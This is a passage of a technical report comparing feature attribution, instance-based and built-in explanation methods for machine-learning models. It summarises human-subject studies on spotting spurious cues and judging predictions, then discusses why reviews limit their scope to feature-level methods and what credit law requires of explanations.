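The rows overlap somewhat. Zhang and colleagues point out that LIME and Datamodels also remove input features or training examples, respectively, before fitting their formulas. They also cite a result that eight common feature-attribution methods, including LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients, approximate the model with a simpler one. The methods differ in which inputs they consider and how they measure the approximation's error.

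The strongest support for this view is that the same problems recur. As earlier examples showed, redundancy can hide the importance of prompt passages, training documents and circuits. Removing random groups can reveal it in all three cases, so researchers in one area can borrow this method from another. They may also find new methods by looking for gaps in the comparison. For example, Zhang and colleagues list methods that use second derivatives for features and training data, but none for components.

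These similarities can hide important differences. Removing a training example properly takes far more computation than removing a word, because the model must be retrained. But a dataset with one example fewer is still an ordinary dataset, while a prompt or network with a part missing may be unlike anything that occurred in training. A technique that works well for features may therefore be unreliable or require too much computation when applied to training examples or parts of a network. The scheme also has no natural place for models with built-in explanations, searches for similar examples, or explanations in words.

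Madsen and colleagues suggest a different approach, which is to ask what an explanation has to get right. They set five conditions:

- The things it refers to are part of the computation.
- It correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them.
- Those changes are of a kind the model met in training.
- The descriptions people read are accurate.
- The explanation covers enough of the output and reports what it leaves out.

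A method's family does not determine which of these conditions it meets. Attention weights meet the first condition but can fail the second, as the equal weights of "the" and "favourite" did. A leaking concept bottleneck can meet the first three but fail the fourth. Integrated gradients is a post-hoc method, but it comes closer to meeting the third condition in a model trained with masks than in an ordinary one, so interpretability by design is partly a matter of degree. The conditions do not apply to Steerling's search for similar training passages, because the search is not meant to show what caused the output.

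Guide Labs wrote the conditions with its own model in mind, and they suit explanations of causes better than comparisons with similar cases. Even so, they are more useful for choosing a method than the name of its family, because a reader can check whether a particular model meets them.

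## How do the three families compare when tested on the same task?

Researchers can test a feature attribution by deleting features and an influence estimate by retraining the model, but these tests do not measure which explanation is more useful to a given person. Comparing the families requires a task that all three could help with, and researchers have used two kinds: finding a cue that a model should not rely on, and judging whether a particular prediction is right.

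### Finding a cue that nobody has named

The auditor in the earlier example suspected the hospital's watermark before testing for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations can also expose a cue that nobody suspects. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. To make a network faulty, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm the fault, they added the cue to images the network had put in other classes and checked that more than 85% switched to the cue's class. For a normal network, they required fewer than 10% to switch.

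The researchers compared heatmaps using SSIM, the similarity measure described earlier, which gives identical maps a score of 1. When an X-ray contained the tag, the faulty bone-age network's maps from the four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map marking only the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The normal network ignored the tag, but its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it.

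Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the maps of the faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert an engineer to the fault. The scores alone don't fully support this conclusion. By their rule of thumb, a score below 0.4 means weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But noisy maps can differ for no meaningful reason, and an engineer with only one network has no normal version to compare it with.

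TCAV, the concept method, detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, but it missed the blur. It was less prone to false alarms. TCAV also needs example images of each concept, so nobody can use it to test for a tag they have not thought of. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not reveal the fault. The researchers also tried to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

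The instance-based explanations came from influence functions, computed on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. When the test image contained the cue and the network was faulty, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue too. But to see this, an engineer would have to choose a test image that contained the cue. Researchers usually take it as a good sign if the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, but here that check was misleading because this happened more often when the network was faulty.

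Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
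|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale, the threshold Adebayo and colleagues use for a rejection. But these people also rated the normal model lower than unwarned TCAV users did. With either SmoothGrad or TCAV, the two models' median ratings differed by one point, with or without the warning, so by this measure SmoothGrad helped as much as TCAV. With influence rankings, the medians did not differ. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to rank the three methods, but they give no reason to prefer influence rankings for this task.

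*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score that can be compared across all types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues could not make this comparison because they judged heatmaps by visual similarity and the other explanations by statistical tests.

### Cues in text

Feature attribution and instance attribution can also work together. Pezeshkpour and colleagues propose training-feature attribution, which finds the training examples that seem most relevant to a prediction and then highlights the words that make them relevant. One version takes the influence I of a training example on the prediction and computes its gradient with respect to that example's own features:

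scores for the words of training example i = ∇_{x_i} I

They tested this on several text classifiers based on BERT. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, but some reviews contained a rating such as "8/10", which the classifier used as a shortcut. Reversing the ratings changed 34% of its predictions. Integrated gradients placed a rating among its five highest-scoring words for 78% of the reviews, and plain gradients did so for 64%. The combined methods ranged from 48% to 99%, depending on the version. Influence alone scored 0%, which was almost inevitable because the test gave every word in a retrieved review the same importance.

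Feature attribution works less well on patterns that involve several words. Another classifier judged whether one sentence followed from another, and it tended to predict that it did when the second sentence reused words from the first. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, so highlighting a word could not show that the overlap mattered. In the training examples, only some of the words overlapped. The best combined method highlighted an overlapping word in 81% of cases, compared with 32% for influence alone and 17% for random choice.

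Influential examples also helped with a classifier that answered yes-or-no questions. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training examples tended to have the same form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore replaced "the same as" with "different from". This should have reversed every answer, but only 23% changed.

The researchers also ran a small test with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. They planted words in film reviews that predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. Each student looked at ten misclassified reviews with each type of explanation and tried to identify the planted words.

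| Explanation | Planted words identified | Inputs tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influence combined with plain gradients | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students knew that certain words might be false cues, but not which ones, so they were better informed than the unwarned group in the dog-breed study. Most of those who saw only the influential reviews gave up early, because they had to read whole texts and guess what the texts had in common. With nine students, the percentages are rough, but the difference between 3.7% and the other two results is large. The method also needs test examples on which the cue causes the model to make a mistake, and someone who doesn't suspect a cue may not have any.

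### Judging whether a prediction is right

A doctor or loan officer usually has a different question, which is whether to accept the model's answer in a particular case. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the three most similar training images from the class the network had chosen, and the rest saw one of three kinds of heatmap. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation (which searches for the small part of the picture that gives the predicted class the highest confidence), and a separate network that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier.

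| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, everyday categories (ImageNet) | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People shown neighbours did best on everyday categories, significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the object map. On dogs, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those shown no explanation.

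The choice of images affected these results. A third of the images were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network mislabel them, and the network was wrong about half of the others. A person who rejected every label would have been right about two thirds of the time, which is better than any group did on the dogs. Most explanations made people more willing to accept the network's label, which lowered their accuracy because most of the labels were wrong.

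Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on unaltered photographs if the network made errors at its usual rate. For everyday categories, people shown only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap and the neighbours each added about four points. For dogs, people shown neighbours reached 82.9%, slightly better than the 81.1% for an automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence. All the other groups did worse than the rule.

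Neighbours seem to help when people can see how they differ from the image. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. For altered photographs of dogs, the neighbours often showed a breed so similar to the correct one that lay people could not tell the two apart.

These results show how useful the explanations were to people, not how faithful they were to the classifier. The object map used no information from the classifier, yet it did about as well as Grad-CAM, so a heatmap may help people mainly by drawing attention to the object. Neighbours may help by showing what the right answer should look like, but that can't be the only reason they help, since every participant saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question.

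### Heatmaps against prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of built-in models against a post-hoc method, with 19 studies of 50 people each. It compared Grad-CAM with three built-in designs on photographs of birds: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores, which gives a heatmap. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree that checks at each step whether a certain part is present. Each explanation came from a different model, and participants did not see the names of the species.

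In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct species, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species chosen from four |
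|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet and BagNet helped most in telling right predictions from wrong ones. People accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones by about 20 percentage points with ProtoPNet and 18 with BagNet, compared with 5 with Grad-CAM and 3 with ProtoTree. When the model was right, Grad-CAM was by far the best for choosing among four species. When the model was wrong, people chose the correct species only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM, which is close to guessing, and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues give no such figure for the prototype models. Built-in interpretability therefore gave no consistent advantage. The comparison is imperfect because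 the four models made different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to spot.

Participants also rated how similar the image parts matched by the prototype models looked to them. For ProtoTree, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. This supports the earlier criticism that parts a network scores as similar may not look similar to people.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test was unfair to prototypes because it hid the similarity scores, split the prototypes by class in a way that many of these models do not, and relied on detailed ratings of vague concepts, though such ratings vary greatly between people. This is a reasonable objection to judging ProtoPNet's full explanation by these results. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations after people in pilot studies found the full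 ProtoTree overwhelming. Its tree has 511 decision points, and participants in the main study had to make only the last two decisions. If lay people need such a reduced version, the faithfulness of the full explanation is of little use to them.

### Examples and over-reliance

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared how LIME and nearest neighbours affect over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong prediction because the model made it. The 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, either guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. The models were random forests (combinations of many decision trees) rather than deep networks. Each participant made 16 decisions alone and then repeated them with the model's help, half with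 LIME and half with two neighbours from the training data. The model was wrong in six of the 16 cases.

LIME did not improve people's decisions, and it increased over-reliance on the model. Neighbours reduced it, and people who used them did better than either people alone or the model alone. Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and their comments suggested some reasons. LIME's coloured highlights drew attention away from the rest of a biography, and one person said the highlights made them "think less". With neighbours, people could form their own opinion first, and they could see when the supposedly similar cases were not very similar.

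But the neighbours gave participants more information than LIME, which shows only how the model weighs the features. Participants saw the model's prediction and the true answer for each neighbour, so they could see where the model had been wrong on a similar case. Copying the nearest neighbour's true answer would have been 63% accurate for income and 60% for professions, close to the model's 62.5% on the cases in the study. The comparison therefore shows that labelled examples can be more useful than LIME scores, but not that examples explain the model better.

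The result may not hold for every kind of example either. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which example-based explanations were worse than feature-based ones at helping people decide when to rely on a model. They note that the earlier studies used different kinds of examples, tasks and data.

### What people like and what helps them

People seem to value explanations even when they don't help much. Participants in the studies by Kim and colleagues would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Yet the same people had accepted most of the wrong predictions. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their results.

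Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think harder, for example by slowing them down, improved their decisions about when to trust the model but made the experience less pleasant. Satisfaction surveys could therefore favour explanations that lead to worse decisions.

Automatic scores are not a good substitute for testing the decisions people make with explanations. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether heatmaps that marked the labelled object more accurately also led to better judgements, and found that the correlation was never above 0.22.

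### Few tests on people, and mostly of older models

Most papers on explainable AI report no tests on people. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers from the past decade, according to *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a report in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation, and 126, or 0.7%, supported their claims with tests on people. The researchers had expected 30% to 40%. The exact share probably depends on the search terms, but even if it were ten times higher, more than 90% of the papers would lack such tests.

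The tests that exist are also narrow. In a survey written in 2022, Ma found that most studies with people used simple models and that few tested explanations of deep networks on non-experts. The comparisons between families described here date from 2021 to 2023 and used image classifiers, BERT and random forests. None involved a large language model that writes long answers, where a person might have to check many claims at once. The influence rankings came from approximations much less accurate than MAGIC, so better estimates might produce more useful examples. Most participants were lay people, students or machine-learning researchers, not radiologists or loan officers who know the subject and bear the consequences of a mistake.

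### Which family suits which purpose?

Nearest neighbours have the best record for helping users decide whether to accept a prediction. They work better when they come with true labels. They need a user who can see relevant differences between cases, so they are a poor choice when the classes look alike to the user, as the dog breeds did.

Feature attribution is the better starting point for finding a false cue that is a single word or a visible mark. Training examples are more useful for a pattern that no single feature shows. The combined method did best when students had to find planted words. Influence rankings alone did badly in both studies where people had to use them to find a false cue. Someone who already suspects a particular cue can test for it directly without any of these methods, as the auditor did with the watermark.

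These comparisons provide the least evidence about built-in models. ProtoPNet helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones somewhat better than Grad-CAM did, but ProtoTree did not. None of the comparisons included neural additive models or concept bottleneck models. They also didn't let users correct a concept, and being able to do so may be the most useful thing a built-in explanation offers.

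## Why would a review confine itself to feature-level methods?

None of the comparisons between the families showed that feature-level explanations are the most useful overall, yet many reviews and studies cover only this family, or only part of it. One reason is that the field is far too large for one publication. Wang and colleagues report that a Google Scholar search for "explainable AI" returns more than 200,000 results. The size of the field doesn't explain, however, why a review limited to one family would choose feature-level methods.

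### The reasons in print

Wang and colleagues restrict their review to gradient methods and give three reasons. Gradients measure how small changes in the input affect the output. Software can compute them for a trained network "without necessitating any changes to the models themselves". Researchers also designed these methods to satisfy axioms such as completeness, which helps when methods disagree and nobody knows the right answer.

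Other authors give different reasons. Cresswell's *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) examines conflicts between goals such as fairness, privacy and explainability. For explainability, he considers only feature-based explanations that work with any model, "due to their applicability across algorithms". In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (2022), Meng, Trinh and colleagues study networks that predict deaths in hospital. They choose feature importance for "its importance and the completeness of its evaluation methods". Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), calls feature-based explanations "currently the most widespread form". She doesn't offer this as an argument for limiting scope, but popularity probably influences many such decisions.

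### Access to the model

Gradient methods need access to the network itself, while LIME needs only its outputs, so the reasons based on access support different feature-level methods. A review that included both gradient methods and LIME could not justify its scope with either reason alone.

Feature-level methods leave the model unchanged, so a hospital can apply them to a finished product. It cannot add a built-in design to one. Instance-based methods, such as influence functions and searches for similar training examples, also leave the model unchanged, but they need the training data, which the owner of a finished model may not have. For a review aimed at people in that position, the need for training data is probably the best reason to leave instance-based methods out.

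### Axioms and evaluation

If Wang and colleagues had chosen methods by the axioms, their review would cover a different set. It includes plain gradients, which fail completeness and the first part of sensitivity. Shapley values satisfy both, but the review leaves them out because they work by removing features.

Satisfying the axioms also does not show that an attribution is faithful in the sense a user needs, as the example of the three banks showed. Axioms are still useful for ruling methods out, because researchers can prove that a method breaks one without knowing the correct scores. This matters more for features than for training examples, whose effect researchers can at least test by retraining the model.

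Meng and colleagues' claim about evaluation is harder to defend, because the many tests for feature-level methods don't amount to a complete evaluation. They had records of 43,005 intensive care stays but no correct attributions to compare with, so they used ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. One method, ArchDetect, ranked first for every network they tried. But ROAR partly tests the data instead of the original model. Deng and colleagues also report that researchers have not accepted any way of evaluating attributions as objective, and that different tests often lead to very different conclusions.

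A better argument for this restriction is that explanations in the same format are easier to compare. If every method gives one score per feature, a researcher can rank the features, delete them in order and compare dozens of methods on the same network. Built-in designs don't allow this, because each explanation comes with its own model, as in the bird studies. Training-data attribution methods can be compared using the linear datamodeling score, but this requires retraining the model many times.

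Even feature-level methods don't all produce explanations in the same format. Camburu distinguishes methods that give each feature a weight from methods that select a subset of features. Suppose a model gives the review "The movie was very good" four stars. A weighting method might assign 3 to "good" and 1 to "very", while a selection method would return both words without ranking them. A benchmark that deletes words in order of importance would then have no order to follow. Camburu also shows that the two kinds of method can have different correct answers for the same prediction, so a common benchmark may penalise a method for an explanation that is correct for its kind.

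### How common are feature-level explanations?

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, and most methods explained single predictions.

The types that Nauta and colleagues count don't match the three families exactly. They list heatmaps and yes-or-no selections of features separately from feature importance, so feature-level methods probably have a larger lead than the feature importance figure alone shows. Their "prototypes" type, by contrast, combines influential training examples, nearest neighbours, concepts and the image parts used by ProtoPNet.

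The survey's search was also limited to titles containing forms of "explain" or "interpret". Neither word appears in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, or in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The survey therefore selects papers by the wording of their titles and may miss important work in any family.

Feature importance seems to have kept its lead at least in explaining models for tabular data. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, report that explanations of these models still rely heavily on methods such as SHAP and LIME. They want researchers to use prototypes more, so they have some interest in describing the field this way.

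Popularity is a good reason to write a review for people who already use these methods and need to know their limits, but it is weak evidence that the methods work. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the papers supported their method only with selected examples, and that a fifth tested it on users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), the source of the figure in Bug's report, found that a far smaller share of the wider literature tests explanations on people.

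Some tests on users are also discouraging. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite an experiment in which people who saw clear feature weights were worse at noticing a model's errors than people who saw only a black box. A review that covers a method because it is popular may make it more popular, whether or not it helps users.

### Does the law ask for feature scores?

Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to want feature-level explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, which usually read like a list of features, such as too low an income or too short a time in the current job. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, describes two ways to identify these reasons when a lender uses a credit-scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people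 who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

Here is a hypothetical applicant, with points for two factors:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Income | 25 | 30 | 40 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls short by 30 points on payment history and 5 on income, so payment history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 10 and 15, so income is the main reason. Both calculations are feature attributions, but they use different baselines.

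However, the rule doesn't require a post-hoc method. A lender with a points system or a neural additive model can read the shortfalls directly from the model. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce similar results, but the reasons given must be the ones that actually led to the refusal. An unfaithful attribution for an opaque model could therefore put a lender in breach of the rule.

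European law leaves the form of the explanation more open. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which began when a phone company in Austria refused to give a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be adequate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

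That suggestion is closer to a counterfactual than to an attribution. The loan applicant whose savings score 1 at all three banks still doesn't know what would happen with higher savings. Attributions may form part of an explanation under either law, but neither requires them. A review written for lenders has equally good reason to include feature-level methods, readable models and counterfactuals.

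### What the narrower scope loses

The most serious loss from confining a review to feature-level methods concerns faults in the training data. Camburu describes a model that had to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often, because hospitals recognised their higher risk and treated them faster. A model that learned this pattern could classify asthma patients as low-risk, and hospitals relying on it could then deny them the treatment that had kept them alive.

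A faithful attribution would show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. A doctor would find this odd, but the attribution would not show where the pattern came from. Nauta and colleagues point out that someone who sees a nonsensical but faithful explanation may blame the explanation method when the fault lies in the data. Tracing the prediction to training examples might turn up asthma patients who had survived, and their records might show how quickly they received care.

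The hospital study by Meng and colleagues had to go beyond attribution for the same reason. Attributions showed that the networks relied on demographic features, which gave the researchers reason to look for bias in the data. They compared how often, and for how long, different groups of patients had received five types of ventilation. They found differences by ethnicity, gender and age, although they caution that other factors could account for them.

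A feature score also doesn't show whether the training data included anything like the input. Karolczak and Stefanowski separate three things a user might check: which features matter, where the decision would change, and whether the training data contain similar cases. Suppose a loan application lists an age of 19 and a credit history of 40 years. An attribution method will divide the model's score between these features as it would for any other applicant. A search for similar training examples would find none close by, which should make a loan officer suspect a typing error. Karolczak and Stefanowski's argument is conceptual, and they don't test it with a new method.

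Feature-only reviews also start from an opaque model and leave out Rudin's question of whether a readable model would have been good enough. A developer could use such a review to choose carefully between SHAP and integrated gradients for a fraud detector and never consider logistic regression, which was almost as accurate as a deep network on the fraud data described earlier.

Finally, the features may be too small or obscure to mean anything. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, show that hiding 80% of a photograph's pixels in an evenly spaced pattern can leave a classifier's performance unchanged. The remaining 20% are enough for the prediction, but a person can't tell from the pattern which part of the object mattered.

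Tables can have the same problem. Each hospital stay in the study by Meng and colleagues has 164 features recorded over 24 hours, which makes 3,936 values. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2021), Samek, Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that these methods assume the reader understands the features. In their example, a network predicts concrete strength. Anyone can understand a score for "cement" or "age", but a score for "superplasticizer" is useful only to an expert.

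### Why other authors chose differently

Vandenhirtz and Vogt chose built-in interpretability because a post-hoc approximation may not behave like the model it is supposed to explain. Their design, P2P, divides an image into regions that people can recognise, selects some of them and hides the rest from the classifier. It reveals more of the image until the classifier reaches a chosen level of confidence.

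The explanation shows exactly which regions the classifier received, but not how it used them. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also discuss a known weakness of such designs. The part that selects the regions sees the whole picture, so it could signal the answer through its choice of regions. They therefore test whether their explanations are faithful. P2P is both built-in and feature-level, so a review of "feature-level methods" that considered only post-hoc ones would miss it.

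Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, chose explanations by example. They object that built-in networks need a different architecture and extra parameters. Their starting point is the representer method described earlier. People can't make sense of a sum over thousands of training examples, but a sum over ten may not match the network. They therefore train the network g together with a simpler explanation model h by minimising

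error of g on the labels + λ · (difference between g and h) + η · (number of examples h uses)

The last term approximates that number, because gradient descent cannot minimise an exact count. For a new input, a user can check whether g and h choose the same category without knowing the right answer. On four small datasets, g was about as accurate as a network trained in the usual way, and h agreed with g more often than an h fitted afterwards did.

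Agreement on the category is a fairly weak form of faithfulness, since two models can agree for different reasons. The method avoids a new architecture, but it requires training the network from the start, so it is no more useful than a built-in design to someone who already has a trained model.

*Alike Parts* (2026) prefers prototypes because real training examples are easier for people to understand than more abstract explanations, though how easy depends on the examples, as the dog photographs showed. But the method also uses feature importance to refine the explanations and choose a more varied set of prototypes, so choosing one family of methods doesn't have to exclude the others.

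### What should a review say about its scope?

Three of the works discussed in this report have titles that begin "Explaining Deep Neural Networks". Samek and colleagues mainly present post-hoc methods that score input features. Camburu covers feature-based explanations and networks that generate their own explanations in words. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* concentrates on self-explanatory designs and the study of units inside networks, and it is the only one of the three whose title indicates the kind of explanation covered.

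Wang and colleagues state their scope well. Their title specifies gradient-based feature attribution, and their introduction lists the other kinds of attribution they leave out (those that remove features, fit a simpler model or pass the output back layer by layer) and explains why. The introduction's main fault is that it divides explanations of single predictions into feature attributions and counterfactuals. This leaves no place for explanations based on training examples, so a newcomer could read the introduction without learning about influence functions.

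The statement by Samek and colleagues is weaker, though candid in other ways. They admit to "a slightly biased point of view" that often draws on their own work, and say they will focus on post-hoc explanation. That focus would also cover influence functions, but the four groups of methods they present all explain predictions through input features. They say this only when they introduce the groups, so a reader could easily conclude that explaining a trained network means scoring its inputs.

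A paper that considers only feature-based methods should draw conclusions about feature attribution, not about explainability in general, because other kinds of explanation can have different problems. For example, Cresswell warns that explanations may be less faithful for some groups of people than for others, citing evidence from post-hoc methods. This problem doesn't arise for a linear model whose weights are the explanation. An instance-based explanation that showed a loan applicant the records of similar customers would create a privacy problem that feature scores don't create in the same form.

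A few sentences like these would prevent most misunderstandings: "This review covers methods that score the input features of a trained network. It does not cover models that people can read directly or methods that trace predictions to training examples, so it cannot help readers decide whether they need an opaque model or find the training data responsible for a fault." The review should also state what access each method requires and what its scores measure, because these differ even among feature-level methods.
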